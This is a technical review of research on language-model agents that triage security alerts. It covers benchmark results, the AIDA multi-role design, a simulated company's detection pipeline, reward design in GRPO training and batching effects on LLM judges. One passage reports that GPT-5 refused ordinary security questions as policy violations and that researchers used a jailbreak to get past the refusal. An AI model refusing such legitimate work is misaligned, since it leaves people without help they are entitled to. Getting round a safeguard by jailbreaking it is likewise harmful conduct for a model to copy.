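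The agents also searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating it, although closing is the riskier decision. Depending on the method, the number of searches before a closure was 0.86 to 1.25 times the number before an escalation. Four of the five methods made fewer successful searches, meaning searches that found something, before closing than before escalating. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation. This result overlaps with the finding on empty searches, because an agent that closes alerts when it finds nothing will have found less before its closures.

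### AIDA: separate roles and a higher bar for closing

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these habits. It splits the investigation of one alert among three roles, each a language model with its own instructions, plus a piece of ordinary code.

The first role, the Strategist, reads the alert and requests searches. The code, called the Executor, runs them and adds the results to a ledger whose entries can't be overwritten. The ledger distinguishes between searches that failed, searches that ran but matched nothing, and searches that found records. After at most five searches, the Strategist must propose a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it. An Adversary then reviews the proposal and the evidence in a separate context, without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts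 the proposal or that a specific piece of evidence is missing.

Finally, a Judge weighs the proposal and the objection. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate the alert, and either a positive benign explanation or a sufficiently complete search to close it. If something important is missing, the Judge can send the Strategist back for another round, up to three rounds in total.

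One alert concerned a successful login to a mail account. The Strategist found seven logins from one internal address within three minutes and proposed, with 95% confidence, to escalate the alert on the grounds that this was too fast for a person. The Adversary objected that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

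On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA closed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts, a false-negative rate of 3.1%. Its investigation load was 18.4%, higher than that of any of the five methods, but 218 of the 230 alerts it escalated were attacks. It cost about $0.11 per alert, compared with $0.016 for Direct-Prompt and $0.107 for CoVe.

The debate between the roles probably contributes less to the results than the design suggests. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing an alert that the Strategist had wrongly proposed to escalate. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist had proposed to close. The researchers also tested stripped-down versions on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks. The Strategist alone caught 50 of the 54, the same number as the full system, using less than a fifth of the tokens (6,737 against 36,988). The full system raised one false alarm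 instead of five, but the overall difference in F1 could be due to chance.

Most of the reduction in missed attacks therefore came before any review took place, and the Strategist's instructions are the likely reason. They tell the model that closing an alert is riskier than escalating it, that it should try other searches when the first ones find nothing, and that a lack of related events does not make an alert benign. In signal detection terms, much of this loosens the criterion for escalating an alert. With its own d′ of 3.3 and AIDA's criterion of about 0.2, Direct-Prompt would have closed roughly 7% of attack alerts and escalated about 3% of benign ones, according to the equal-variance model. AIDA did better on both measures, so it also improved discrimination somewhat. None of the tests gave Direct-Prompt the Strategist's instructions, which would have been an easy way to measure the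 effect of the instructions alone.

AIDA also worked with a small open model. Qwen3.5 9B, which has 9 billion parameters and can run on an organization's own hardware, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, catching 50 of 54 attacks and raising one false alarm. Model size didn't reliably predict performance. GPT-OSS 120B caught 61% of the attacks, Gemma4 31B caught all of them but raised 31 false alarms, and Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54. An operator who changes the model inside the same system can't assume that the error rates will stay the same.

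### One scenario and two rules

In ALERT-BENCH, 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from two Wazuh rules, one for a web server returning a "bad request" error and the other for repeated errors of that kind from the same source. Neither rule produced any of the benign alerts in the sample. A two-line program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed 2.2% of attack alerts and raised no false alarms, beating AIDA on both measures.

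The five methods' failures still count, because GPT-4.1 had no way to know which rules were informative. An isolated web error is usually harmless, so closing one is an understandable mistake. But the test provides very little evidence about the hardest part of triage, which is separating an attack from a benign trigger when the same rule flags both. AIDA did poorly outside the two main rules, missing all three alerts from the service scan and one of the two from the intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the administrator-rights alerts are the kind a SOC would least like to miss.

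The researchers also refined AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario, so the instructions may be tailored to this attack. They then tested the finished system on a second scenario with more varied attacks, including data theft and password cracking. Of 337 alerts, 20 were attacks (5.9%), and AIDA caught 19 of them with two false alarms. This result is encouraging, but the test was small and did not include the five simpler methods. AIDA missed the remaining attack after another uninformative search. The Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once in a scan, so the search returned only the original alert, and neither the Adversary nor the Judge flagged the problem.

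A false-negative rate per alert also overstates the danger when one attack sets off many alerts. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from the directory guessing and 47 of the 94 from the WordPress probing, so a person would have heard about both attacks many times. The paper's confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 225 alerts as independent tests of the agent even though many came from the same attack.

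AIDA's precision of 95% also depends on the unrealistically high share of real threats in the sample. If only one alert in a thousand were a real threat and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 8%.

### Studies that report higher accuracy

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 98% accuracy on 100 alerts and 97.1% on another 35. Part of the apparent conflict with Direct-Prompt's 40% false-negative rate on ALERT-BENCH comes from the use of different measures. Direct-Prompt's accuracy works out to 92.6%, because it was right about nearly all of the benign alerts, which made up 82% of the sample.

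The false-negative rates do differ, though. On the set of 100, GPT-5 closed 2 of the 50 real threats and Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed none. The supplied evidence is a better explanation than the balanced sample, which can't affect the false-negative rate because that rate depends only on the real threats. Every alert came with a recording of the network traffic around it, cut down to about 10,000 packets, and the source data for this set kept benign and malicious traffic in separate files. The agent had to analyze the recording with command-line tools, but it never had to decide where in a company's logs to look, so it was unlikely to find nothing and conclude that the alert was harmless.

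The models differed as well. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, was given the same recordings and still closed 7 of the 50 real threats and escalated 18 of the 50 benign alerts. No one has run GPT-5 on ALERT-BENCH or GPT-4.1 on these recordings, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the evidence.

The second set is too small to add much. It had 5 real threats, and each of the four models that took the test caught 4 of them. Missing one in five is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 4% to 62%. Since the other 30 alerts were benign, an agent that closed everything would have scored 85.7%, the same as DeepSeek-Reasoner. GPT-5 rejected the security questions as violations of its usage policy, so the researchers had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

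The same paper includes 25 longer investigations, in which the models answered 229 questions about how an incident unfolded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 investigations, and GPT-5 did so in 5. Working out what happened was evidently much harder for the models than reaching the right verdict on a prepared case.

In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report another high figure, 93.7% accuracy in identifying threats. They fine-tuned separate models for different kinds of attack and gave them alerts already converted to a standard format. The models did not search for evidence. Their labels grade an alert's risk and name the type of threat, so the figure can't be converted into a share of real threats closed.

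Results on real alerts are less impressive. Wei and colleagues, some of whom work for a security vendor, tested CORTEX, a system of several agents, on investigations recorded in working SOCs. On alerts that needed action, CORTEX had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single model with search tools and 0.61 for a model without tools. Tools and extra computing helped in this test, unlike in ALERT-BENCH. CORTEX follows prepared checks for each type of alert, which may be why its extra searches were more useful. The paper reports F1 and false-positive rates but no false-negative rate, so the danger of CORTEX's closures is hard to compare with that of AIDA's.

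### Judging from the alert alone

*Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models classify alerts without searching for more evidence. The team, led from the University of Gloucestershire, used 178 alerts from a small laboratory network, of which 104 (58%) were real. They sent each alert separately to eight models with only a two-sentence instruction. The table shows six of the eight models and the best conventional classifier, with d′ calculated from the published error rates.

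| Judge | Real threats closed | Benign alerts escalated | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 3.8% | 90.5% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% | 70.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 6.7% | 33.8% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.7% | 54.1% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.8% | 29.7% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 44.2% | 10.8% | 1.4 |
| Linear support vector machine | 10.6% | 13.5% | 2.4 |

GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-4.1, were about equally good at telling real threats from benign alerts, but GPT-4o closed 5.8% of real threats and GPT-4.1 closed 29.8%. The difference arose because GPT-4.1 needed more evidence before escalating an alert. DeepSeek's two models differ in the same way, by a wider margin. Olmo 3 had the lowest false-negative rate, but only because it escalated nearly everything. An operator who upgrades a model could therefore see the false-negative rate jump and might well blame the workload, even though the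 alerts are the same and the model's ability has hardly changed.

The same version of GPT-4.1 had a d′ of about 3.3 on ALERT-BENCH with Direct-Prompt, compared with 1.1 here. Search tools may account for some of the difference, but the alerts were also harder to tell apart. Some of the benign ones came from actions the researchers had chosen to look suspicious, such as an administrator mistyping a password several times or running a script with encoded commands. A model's discrimination depends on the set of alerts, so a figure from one benchmark can't be assumed to hold on another.

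The best score went to the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that learns from labeled examples which words separate real threats from benign alerts. It had the advantage of training on other alerts from the same laboratory, while the language models saw no examples. Some of the words it relied on may be specific to that laboratory. Even so, Rieger and colleagues reasonably argue that a team with good labels should first try this method, which takes little compute.

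In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) paired an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" with two half-hour windows of logs from the same web server. One window contained an attack, including 286 failed logins to a single account, and the other did not. Four fairly cheap models (GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B) judged each window 100 times. In the simple version, a model saw the alert and a brief summary of the network log. In the full version, it first chose from a menu of prepared queries and searched the text logs for keywords, then summarized the findings and gave a verdict.

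No model ever called the attack malicious when it had only the summary. With the queries, the models called it malicious in 81% to 100% of runs and wrongly called it benign in at most 4%. The 100 runs show how consistent a model is, but they repeat one case, so the study covers only one attack and one quiet half hour.

It does suggest one way to deal with missing evidence. The models could answer "uncertain", an option that ALERT-BENCH did not offer. The paper's results show that, without queries, three of the four models mostly answered "uncertain" during the attack and only Gemma always answered "benign", although the paper's text describes these failures as benign verdicts. An operator could send the uncertain cases to a person, which would be safer than closing them. But the option is only useful if a model doesn't choose it every time. GPT-5-mini also answered "uncertain" in all 100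 runs on the quiet window, so it would have sent all those false alarms to a person.

None of these studies varied the number of alerts, and each investigation started without earlier verdicts in the model's context, so they can't show whether alert volume or earlier verdicts change a model's judgment. In ALERT-BENCH, the agent's searches could still have returned noise from the alert stream. But Tsegai and colleagues kept repeated runs affordable by building the main test on the scenario with the fewest alerts of the dataset's eight, so the searches probably returned less irrelevant material than they would have in the other seven.

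## A simulated company in which alert volume and noise are varied

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, published in November 2026, Jérémy Canale built a simulated company where alert volume can be varied to test whether triage gets worse as it rises. The simulation includes the company's logs, the monitors that read them and the triage agent, so one can see at which stage attacks get lost. When the company grows tenfold, the share of attacks that analysts find falls by about half, but the loss occurs before any language model reads an alert.

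### The company and its attacks

The company has 200 employees with 343 devices, 16 internal applications, and 23 services running on 166 servers. Canale modeled it on what Google has published about its infrastructure. Its 35 log sources record 415,040 events a day, such as login requests, database queries and commands run on servers. The events share identifiers, so software can link a person to a laptop, the laptop to a login session, and the session to a program on a server.

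The simulator adds 26 types of attack and labels every event that is part of an attack. In one type, an engineer takes emergency access to the servers when there is no emergency. In another, an account logs in from Zurich and, 40 minutes later, from São Paulo. The simulator also adds innocent activity that resembles an attack, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage, or backups that copy a lot of data at night. Canale wrote 16 of the attack types before fixing the detection rules and the other ten afterwards, to see how the system handles attacks that nobody tuned it for.

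### From events to verdicts

Detectors read the events and produce signals. Some are fixed rules, such as one that fires when a service on a server opens a command shell. Others use the first 12 hours to learn what is normal for each person, device and service, and fire when something departs from it.

A fusion stage combines the signals about one person, device or service into a risk score. In the version Canale recommends, each signal gets a weight

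w = s / (1 + f/10)

where s is the detector's score and f is the number of times a day that the rule fires. A score of 0.9 from a rule that fires twice a day has a weight of 0.75, but the same score from a rule that fires 90 times a day has a weight of 0.09. Each signal raises the risk from r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), so two signals with a weight of 0.5 bring it from zero to 0.75. The risk halves every six hours. An alert goes out when the risk reaches 0.7, as long as two different rules contributed or one signal weighed at least 0.5.

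A variant called graph fusion also passes 40% of each signal's weight to linked people, devices and services. Weak evidence about a laptop, a login session and a server program can then add up to an alert about one person.

The detectors and the fusion stage together act as the monitor, and a language model triages the alerts. Every call starts with a fresh context and gives the model one alert, some of the events behind it, and facts such as the person's role and usual working hours. The model answers "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and states how confident it is. In the basic version, a "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert.

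### Counting attacks instead of alerts

Canale's main measure is recall within a limit of ten false positives a day. Recall is the share of attacks for which at least one alert reaches the analysts. Canale sorts a pipeline's alerts by score and goes down the list until more than ten benign ones per day have come up. Noisy pipelines do badly on this measure, as the base-rate arithmetic would suggest. Rules that look at single events detect 73% of attacks overall, but they raise 4,640 false positives a day and detect no attacks within the limit. Graph fusion detects 71% within the limit if its rules are "tuned", meaning that they have exceptions for activity known to be harmless.

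The measure slightly overstates performance because it uses a cut-off chosen with hindsight. When Canale fixed the cut-offs in advance on other simulated periods, the tuned fusion pipelines had nearly the same recall but exceeded ten false positives a day in two to four of the seven test periods. The budget also excludes the time analysts spend on alerts about real attacks.

Canale counts closed attack alerts separately from lost attacks because one attack can raise several alerts. An attack counts as lost only if the monitor detected it and the model then closed every alert about it.

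### Ten times the people and traffic

Canale increased the company's people and traffic up to tenfold while keeping the analysts' budget at ten false positives a day. One pipeline sends the most severe server alarms straight to analysts and fuses the other signals. Its recall within the budget fell from 0.62 to 0.32.

The loss arises when the pipeline ranks the alerts. With ten times as much ordinary activity, more benign alerts get high scores and push attacks so far down the list that the analysts run out of time before reaching them. None of the eight pipelines in this test included a language model, so the loss can't be due to one. Computing power wasn't the problem either, since each event took about the same amount of computation.

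A triage agent might show no sign of this loss. False positives from the single-event rules rose from about 4,600 to 65,000 a day, but those from the basic fusion pipeline rose only from 31 to 34. An agent triaging that pipeline's alerts would have had almost the same number of false alarms to dismiss in a company ten times as large.

The one-line weighting formula is probably one cause, because it discounts any rule that fires often. Another of Canale's experiments shows how strong this effect can be. Fusion detected 70% of attacks by new malicious programs when employees installed no other new software. When they installed 300 harmless new programs a day, "never seen before" became a common signal, its weight fell sharply, and recall dropped to 5%. The number of false positives hardly changed. Adding a classifier that examined the programs raised recall to 93%. The formula's discounting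 resembles the way an analyst learns to distrust a frequent alarm.

The fusion stage performed worse when it retained risk for longer. Increasing the half-life of the risk from one hour to 24 raised false positives from 9.7 to 120 a day and lowered recall within the budget from 0.56 to 0.33, because harmless signals built up faster than evidence of attacks.

Recall falls from 0.62 to 0.32 if the company hires no more analysts as it grows. Canale doesn't report what recall would have been if the budget had grown too. It also never runs the language model in the larger company, so it can't show whether the model's own verdicts would change there.

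### When the detectors can't keep up

Canale also replayed the logs at up to 300,000 times normal speed, so that events arrived faster than the detectors could process them. Once an event had waited 60 seconds, the system followed one of three policies: keep everything in a queue, drop new events, or drop only performance data, which makes up 14% of events and contributes almost nothing to detection. The table shows recall under each policy, along with either the 99th-percentile alert delay or the share of events dropped.

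| Replay speed | Queue everything | Drop new events | Discard performance data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000× | 0.70, 10 seconds | 0.70, 0.2% dropped | 0.70, 18 seconds |
| 30,000× | 0.70, 4.7 hours | 0.69, 25% dropped | 0.69, 3.8 hours |
| 100,000× | 0.70, 85 hours | 0.43, 72% dropped | 0.69, 62 hours |
| 300,000× | 0.70, 315 hours | 0.26, 92% dropped | 0.69, 255 hours |

The constant recall in the first column is misleading, because an alert counts as a detection however late it arrives. After 85 hours, an intruder may well have finished. Dropping a quarter of the events reduced detections by less than 2%, presumably because most attacks leave several traces. That is a smaller loss than the proportional one Canale describes. All of these results concern events waiting for detectors, and Canale didn't overload the triage agent.

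### What the model closes

Canale ran the triage tests on two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, with the latter set to a low level of reasoning. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Hydrogen as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday work, and *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) ranks it below Google's more powerful Carbon and Argon models. The results therefore do not show the best that current models could do.

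The main test covered two simulated days with 73 attacks. The basic fusion stage detected 39 of the attacks and raised 114 alerts during the scored period. In 59 of those alerts, the model saw at least one event from an attack.

| Triage | False positives a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-lite with a closing policy | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
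| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Without a closing policy or search tools, the two models removed about 90% of the false positives but left 31% to 44% of the detected attacks with no alert. Recall over all 73 attacks fell from 0.53 to 0.37 with Gemini 4 and to 0.30 with flash-lite.

The error rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.6 for Gemini 4 and 1.3 for flash-lite, which puts Gemini 4 at the bottom of the human range in *SIR-Bench*. Both models also had a fairly strict criterion (a c of about 0.5 and 0.7). They missed attacks partly because their threshold for calling something an attack was high and partly because they were not very good at telling attacks from harmless activity. Local knowledge helped them tell the two apart. When Canale removed the facts about people and devices from the prompt, recall with flash-lite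 fell from 0.30 to 0.21 with no change in false positives.

Inconsistency doesn't explain the missed attacks, because a repeat of the triage run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, including those from the warm-up. A model can apply the same standard to every alert, as vendors promise, and still miss a third of the attacks.

### The same model behind a cleaner first stage

The alerts the monitor passed on mattered more than any change to the triage step. On the same two simulated days, 37% of attacks reached analysts when Gemini 4 triaged alerts from basic fusion, and 67% did when it triaged alerts from graph fusion with tuned rules. Both setups left 3.3 false positives a day. The second setup also included a closing policy, but the policy accounted for only about two percentage points of recall in a separate comparison.

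Graph fusion detected 67% of the attacks before the model read anything, while basic fusion detected 53%. This difference accounts for nearly half of the improvement. The rest came from the model, which lost 12 attacks with basic fusion and none with graph fusion.

The counts don't suggest that Gemini 4 made better judgments when its input was cleaner. Over three simulated periods, it closed 109 of the 395 graph fusion alerts that showed it an attack (28%, compared with 36% with basic fusion) and 61 of the 87 others (70%, compared with about 90%). This gives a d′ of about 1.1, which is lower than with basic fusion. The two sets of alerts aren't strictly comparable, since the closing policy kept the riskiest ones away from the model. Even so, attacks seem to have survived triage mainly because each one raised more alerts. Graph fusion spreads the evidence of an attack over several people and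 devices, so every attack that had an alert closed in these periods still had another.

The redundancy increases the analysts' workload. They received about 124 alerts a day from the graph pipeline, compared with about 29 from basic fusion with Gemini 4. Almost all of the extra alerts were about real attacks, of which the simulated company has 49 a day.

### The closing policy

The complete pipeline limits in advance what the model may decide. Any rare and severe signal, and any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more, goes to an analyst without a call to the model. The model triages the rest, but a "benign" verdict closes an alert only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.9.

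In the first three simulated periods, the monitor detected 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, so only the other 25 depended on the model. Gemini 4 lost none of those 25 and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Zero losses in 25 attacks is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 13%.

Canale then generated three new periods after fixing the design:

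| | Attacks that reach analysts | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three periods, no model | 61% | 17.8 | – |
| First three periods, Gemini 4 | 61% | 5.8 | 0 of 127 |
| New periods, no model | 59% | 20.0 | – |
| New periods, Gemini 4 | 57% | 5.8 | 4 of 128 |

Losing 4 of 128 is still far better than losing 12 of 39, but most of the protection came from the monitor and its redundant alerts. When Canale removed the closing policy but kept graph fusion, Gemini 4 lost about four attacks in the first three periods instead of none, and left 2.5 fewer false positives a day.

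A closing policy can't recover attacks that never raised an alert. In the first three periods, the pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types its rules were tuned on (88%), but only 14 of 81 attacks of the ten later types (17%). Gemini 4 changed neither number, so the failure on unfamiliar attacks came entirely from the monitor.

### A reward that favors closing

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to triage alerts. It first learned from labeled examples (supervised tuning). It then went through reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO, in which the model answers the same alert several times and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The main part of the reward depended on the verdict:

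| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If it is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Benign (closes the alert) | −1 | +1 |

Suppose an alert has a probability p of being an attack. On average, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, sending it for review earns 0.5p, and calling it malicious earns 1.5p − 0.5. Closing earns more than review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4. Calling the alert malicious earns more than review only when p is above 0.5, so closing is the best of the three answers for any p below 0.4.

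That is a very high threshold for a security team. Reviewing an attack earns 1.5 more than closing it, and closing a benign alert earns 1 more than reviewing it, so under this reward a missed attack is only one and a half times as bad as a needless review. If a missed attack were ten times as bad, closing an alert would be worthwhile only when p was below about 9%.

Canale tested the effect on unfamiliar attacks by leaving the ten later attack types out of training and running GRPO six times from the same supervised model. One run added a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Two others raised the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5.

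| Model | Familiar attack alerts closed (of 170) | Unfamiliar attack alerts closed (of 83) | Benign alerts closed (of 159) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| GRPO, run 1 | 34% | 86% | 99% |
| GRPO, run 2 | 14% | 57% | 95% |
| GRPO, run 3 | 17% | 67% | 94% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 17% | 71% | 95% |
| GRPO, run 2 with fivefold penalty | 13% | 43% | 96% |
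| GRPO, run 3 with fivefold penalty | 18% | 70% | 96% |

In all six runs, GRPO made the model close more alerts of every kind. On familiar attacks, d′ was about 2.5 before GRPO and between 2.5 and 2.9 afterwards, so the model escalated less readily but was no worse at telling attacks from benign alerts. On unfamiliar attacks, d′ fell in five of the six runs, from 1.6 to between 1.1 and 1.5. Attacks made up more than half of the alerts in the training data, so a shortage of them can't be the reason. The second supervised pass, by contrast, improved discrimination on both kinds of attack.

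The reward is a plausible cause, but Canale calls this a hypothesis. Checking it would require knowing what probability of attack the model assigns to each alert, but the trained models stated a confidence of 0.9 every time. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of answers in each run had any effect on the model, because in the others all the answers earned the same reward. In a different setup, with a model that had trained on all the attack types, a single GRPO run reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. Canale suggests that GRPO may move a model toward the closing rate its reward favors, whether the model starts above or below that rate.

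The fivefold penalty was a weak test of the explanation. It should have lowered the threshold from 40% to about 15%, but wrongful closures of unfamiliar attacks fell in one run and rose slightly in the other. GRPO scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is from its group's average. If seven of eight answers ask for review and one closes an attack, that one's reward is 2.47 standard deviations below the average whether the penalty is 1 or 5. The larger penalty only matters in groups with at least three different rewards.

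The confidence was always 0.9 because every supervised example contained that number, and this made the confidence part of the closing policy useless. When a model with one supervised pass replaced Gemini 4 in the complete pipeline, it missed 15 of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it. The version with two passes missed none of them, but it left 10.2 false positives a day instead of 5.8.

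Canale recommends calculating confidence outside the model's own text, but did not test this. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, using real Windows alerts labeled by people at the security company CrowdStrike. GRPO with a simple right-or-wrong reward raised their model's accuracy on validation data by six points, to 87.7%, so reinforcement learning doesn't always harm triage. They then trained a second model to estimate whether each verdict was correct, and set the cut-off for closing alerts so that 98% of those closed in the validation data were benign. On alerts from the following week, only 90.8% of those closed were benign, so the share of real threats among them rose from 2% to about 9%. This may be because the alerts changed, or because the researchers also used the validation data to choose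 the second model.

### Limits of the simulation

Canale worked alone and wrote the design essay that the study evaluates, although the code and result files are public and many of the findings are unfavorable to the design. The triage results come from a handful of two-day periods, and the comparison of 0.37 with 0.67 comes from only one. The simulated company of 200 people also faces about 49 attacks a day, far more than any real company would. At a realistic rate of attacks, benign alerts would take up most of the analysts' day.

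The simulated company also has ideal logging. Every system keeps records, and the records contain all the identifiers that link them, unless an experiment removes them. This favors graph fusion, which depends on those links, so its advantage over basic fusion is a best case. Even in the simulation, fusion raised 64% more false positives without the list of who owns which device.

The most discouraging check used 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include known intrusions by a team of testers. The records come from a single source and have no tables linking people to devices. With a limit of 100 false positives a day, Canale's pipelines detected the testers only once, with an alert that covered 19 of the 169 intrusions.

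## Experiments on judging many items in one prompt

In the benchmarks and in Canale's simulation, the model judged one alert per call. This gets expensive as alerts multiply, because every call repeats the same instructions. An operator can save money by putting 25 or 100 alerts in each prompt, but a growing queue could then affect the model's verdicts even if the individual alerts are no harder. Experiments on comments, exam answers and research papers show that batching changes many individual verdicts, often while barely changing accuracy.

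### What batching saves

Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each alert takes 500. Judging 10,000 alerts one at a time then uses 25 million input tokens. Judging them in batches of 25 uses 5.8 million, 77% fewer, because each batch includes the instructions only once, or 80 tokens per alert.

*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from social science. Labeling 100,000 texts on four questions takes 400,000 calls if each call covers one text and one question. With 25 texts and all four questions in each prompt, it takes 4,000 calls and costs over 80% less.

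Batching saves a smaller share of tokens when the agent looks up evidence, because the evidence differs from alert to alert. Direct-Prompt used 5,075 tokens per alert in ALERT-BENCH. If 2,000 of those were shared instructions, batches of 25 would save about 38% of the tokens. Batching is therefore most attractive for a quick first pass that reads only the alerts.

### The same item in different batches

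Batching is harmless if the verdict on an item doesn't depend on what else is in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, call such a judge separable. An item's context, in their definition, consists of its position in the prompt, the set of other items, and the order of those items. A judge is separable if

Yᵢ(c) = Yᵢ(c′)

for every item i and any two contexts c and c′, where Y is the verdict. Nothing in the design of an ordinary language model guarantees this. By the time the model writes its verdict on the twelfth of 25 items, its context contains the other 24 items and its own first eleven verdicts.

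Xie and Alanwar tested separability on three tasks with 2,000 items each. The models rated how harmful social media comments were, graded short answers to science questions, and guessed from the text of a review how many stars the customer had given. Each rating became a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a comment was at least an insult aimed at a person. The models judged every item alone and in batches of 25, using three random splits of the items into batches. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters did all three tasks, and four with 14 to 32 billion did the first two.

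One student correctly wrote that an organism's optimum condition lies in its range of tolerance. Qwen3-4B graded the answer correct with 97% probability when it was alone in the prompt. In two of the three random batches, the model graded the same answer only partly correct, once with a probability that rounds to 100%. In the third, it graded the answer correct again.

Because models also change some verdicts after trivial edits, the researchers renamed the items' labels, reworded the instructions, and checked for numerical noise from the hardware. For the smaller models on comments and science answers, the most disruptive of these changed 4% to 8% of decisions, while a new random batch changed 11% to 22%. For the larger models, a new batch changed 6% to 15%, which was 4 to 9 percentage points more than the most disruptive edit. On star ratings, a much easier task, a new batch changed only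 3% to 4%.

The table shows results on the comment task for four of the smaller models. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen harmful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it measures how well the model separates the two kinds of comment without depending on a threshold.

| Model | Decisions changed by a new batch | Changed by a trivial edit | AUROC, alone → batched | Comments flagged, alone → batched |
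|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 4.6% | 0.781 → 0.777 | 58% → 60% |
| Gemma-4 (E4B) | 13.0% | 4.4% | 0.827 → 0.835 | 49% → 31% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 15.7% | 5.9% | 0.824 → 0.834 | 59% → 43% |
| GLM-4 9B | 16.2% | 6.5% | 0.805 → 0.772 | 48% → 48% |

Gemma and Granite became much stricter about what to flag, with no loss of discrimination. A triage agent that changed in this way would close more alerts about real threats, and its AUROC would not show the change. For GLM-4, 16% of decisions depended on the batch, but the model flagged the same share of comments as before because the changes in each direction canceled out.

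Accuracy can miss such changes because two runs can make the same number of mistakes on different items. If two runs have error rates e₁ and e₂ and both are wrong on a share e₁₂ of the items, they disagree on a share e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂. For example, two runs that are each wrong on 20 items out of 100 disagree on none if they make the same mistakes and on 40 if their mistakes don't overlap.

Using smaller batches helps only somewhat. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of the models' decisions differed from those they made on single items. With fifty, 12% to 23% differed. Most of the effect therefore appears with the first few added items rather than building gradually as the batch grows. The models' confidence only partly predicted which decisions would change. Decisions made with high confidence when the item was shown alone still changed between batches 6% to 21% of the time.

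### Order, position and neighbors

A new random batch changes an item's position, its neighbors and their order at once. Xie and Alanwar separated their effects by changing some and holding the others fixed. On the comment task, Qwen3-4B changed 9.3% of its decisions when only the other comments were reordered, 12.3% when the whole batch was reordered, and 13.1% when comments were judged in a new random batch. Most of the changes therefore came from rearranging the same 25 comments.

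Across the five smaller models, the order of the neighbors accounted for 42% to 69% of the variation in scores between batches, and the item's own position for 9% to 32%. In a more precise follow-up, the choice of neighbors accounted for 11% to 22%. Reordering the neighbors changed 4% of decisions on items in first place, compared with 10% to 12% at the other positions tested, presumably because the model gives its first verdict before it has written any others. When the researchers edited the models' half-finished answers, swapping in the verdicts from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and swapping in another batch's texts changed 9% to 26%, so both affect the decisions.

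The size of these effects is surprising given how little the AUROC moves. Xie and Alanwar explain it with a threshold model much like the one in signal detection theory, except that the batch nudges each item's score up or down. A nudge only changes the decision if the score was already close to the threshold. The number of changed decisions therefore grows with the typical size of a nudge, which is the square root of its variance. Let D be the share of the total variance in scores that a change of batch contributes. If the threshold is at the median score, the share of decisions that change is

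arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π

A D of 1% changes 4.5% of decisions, and a D of 10% changes 14.4%. The loss of AUROC is proportional to D, so it can be too small to notice even when many decisions change.

The square root is also why voting reduces changed decisions slowly. BatchPrompt judges the same batch in several random orders and takes the majority verdict on each item. Averaging the scores from nine orders would divide the variance due to order and position by nine, but would divide the number of decisions changed by that variance only by about three. A majority vote does worse than an average because it ignores how far each score was from the threshold. It also can't remove the effect of the other items in the batch, which are the same in every order. In the experiment, votes over three orders left 71% to 76% of the changed decisions, votes over five left 60% to 69%, and votes over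 nine left 52% to 60%. In the invented example above, five orders would use 2,900 tokens per alert, more than the 2,500 needed to judge each alert alone.

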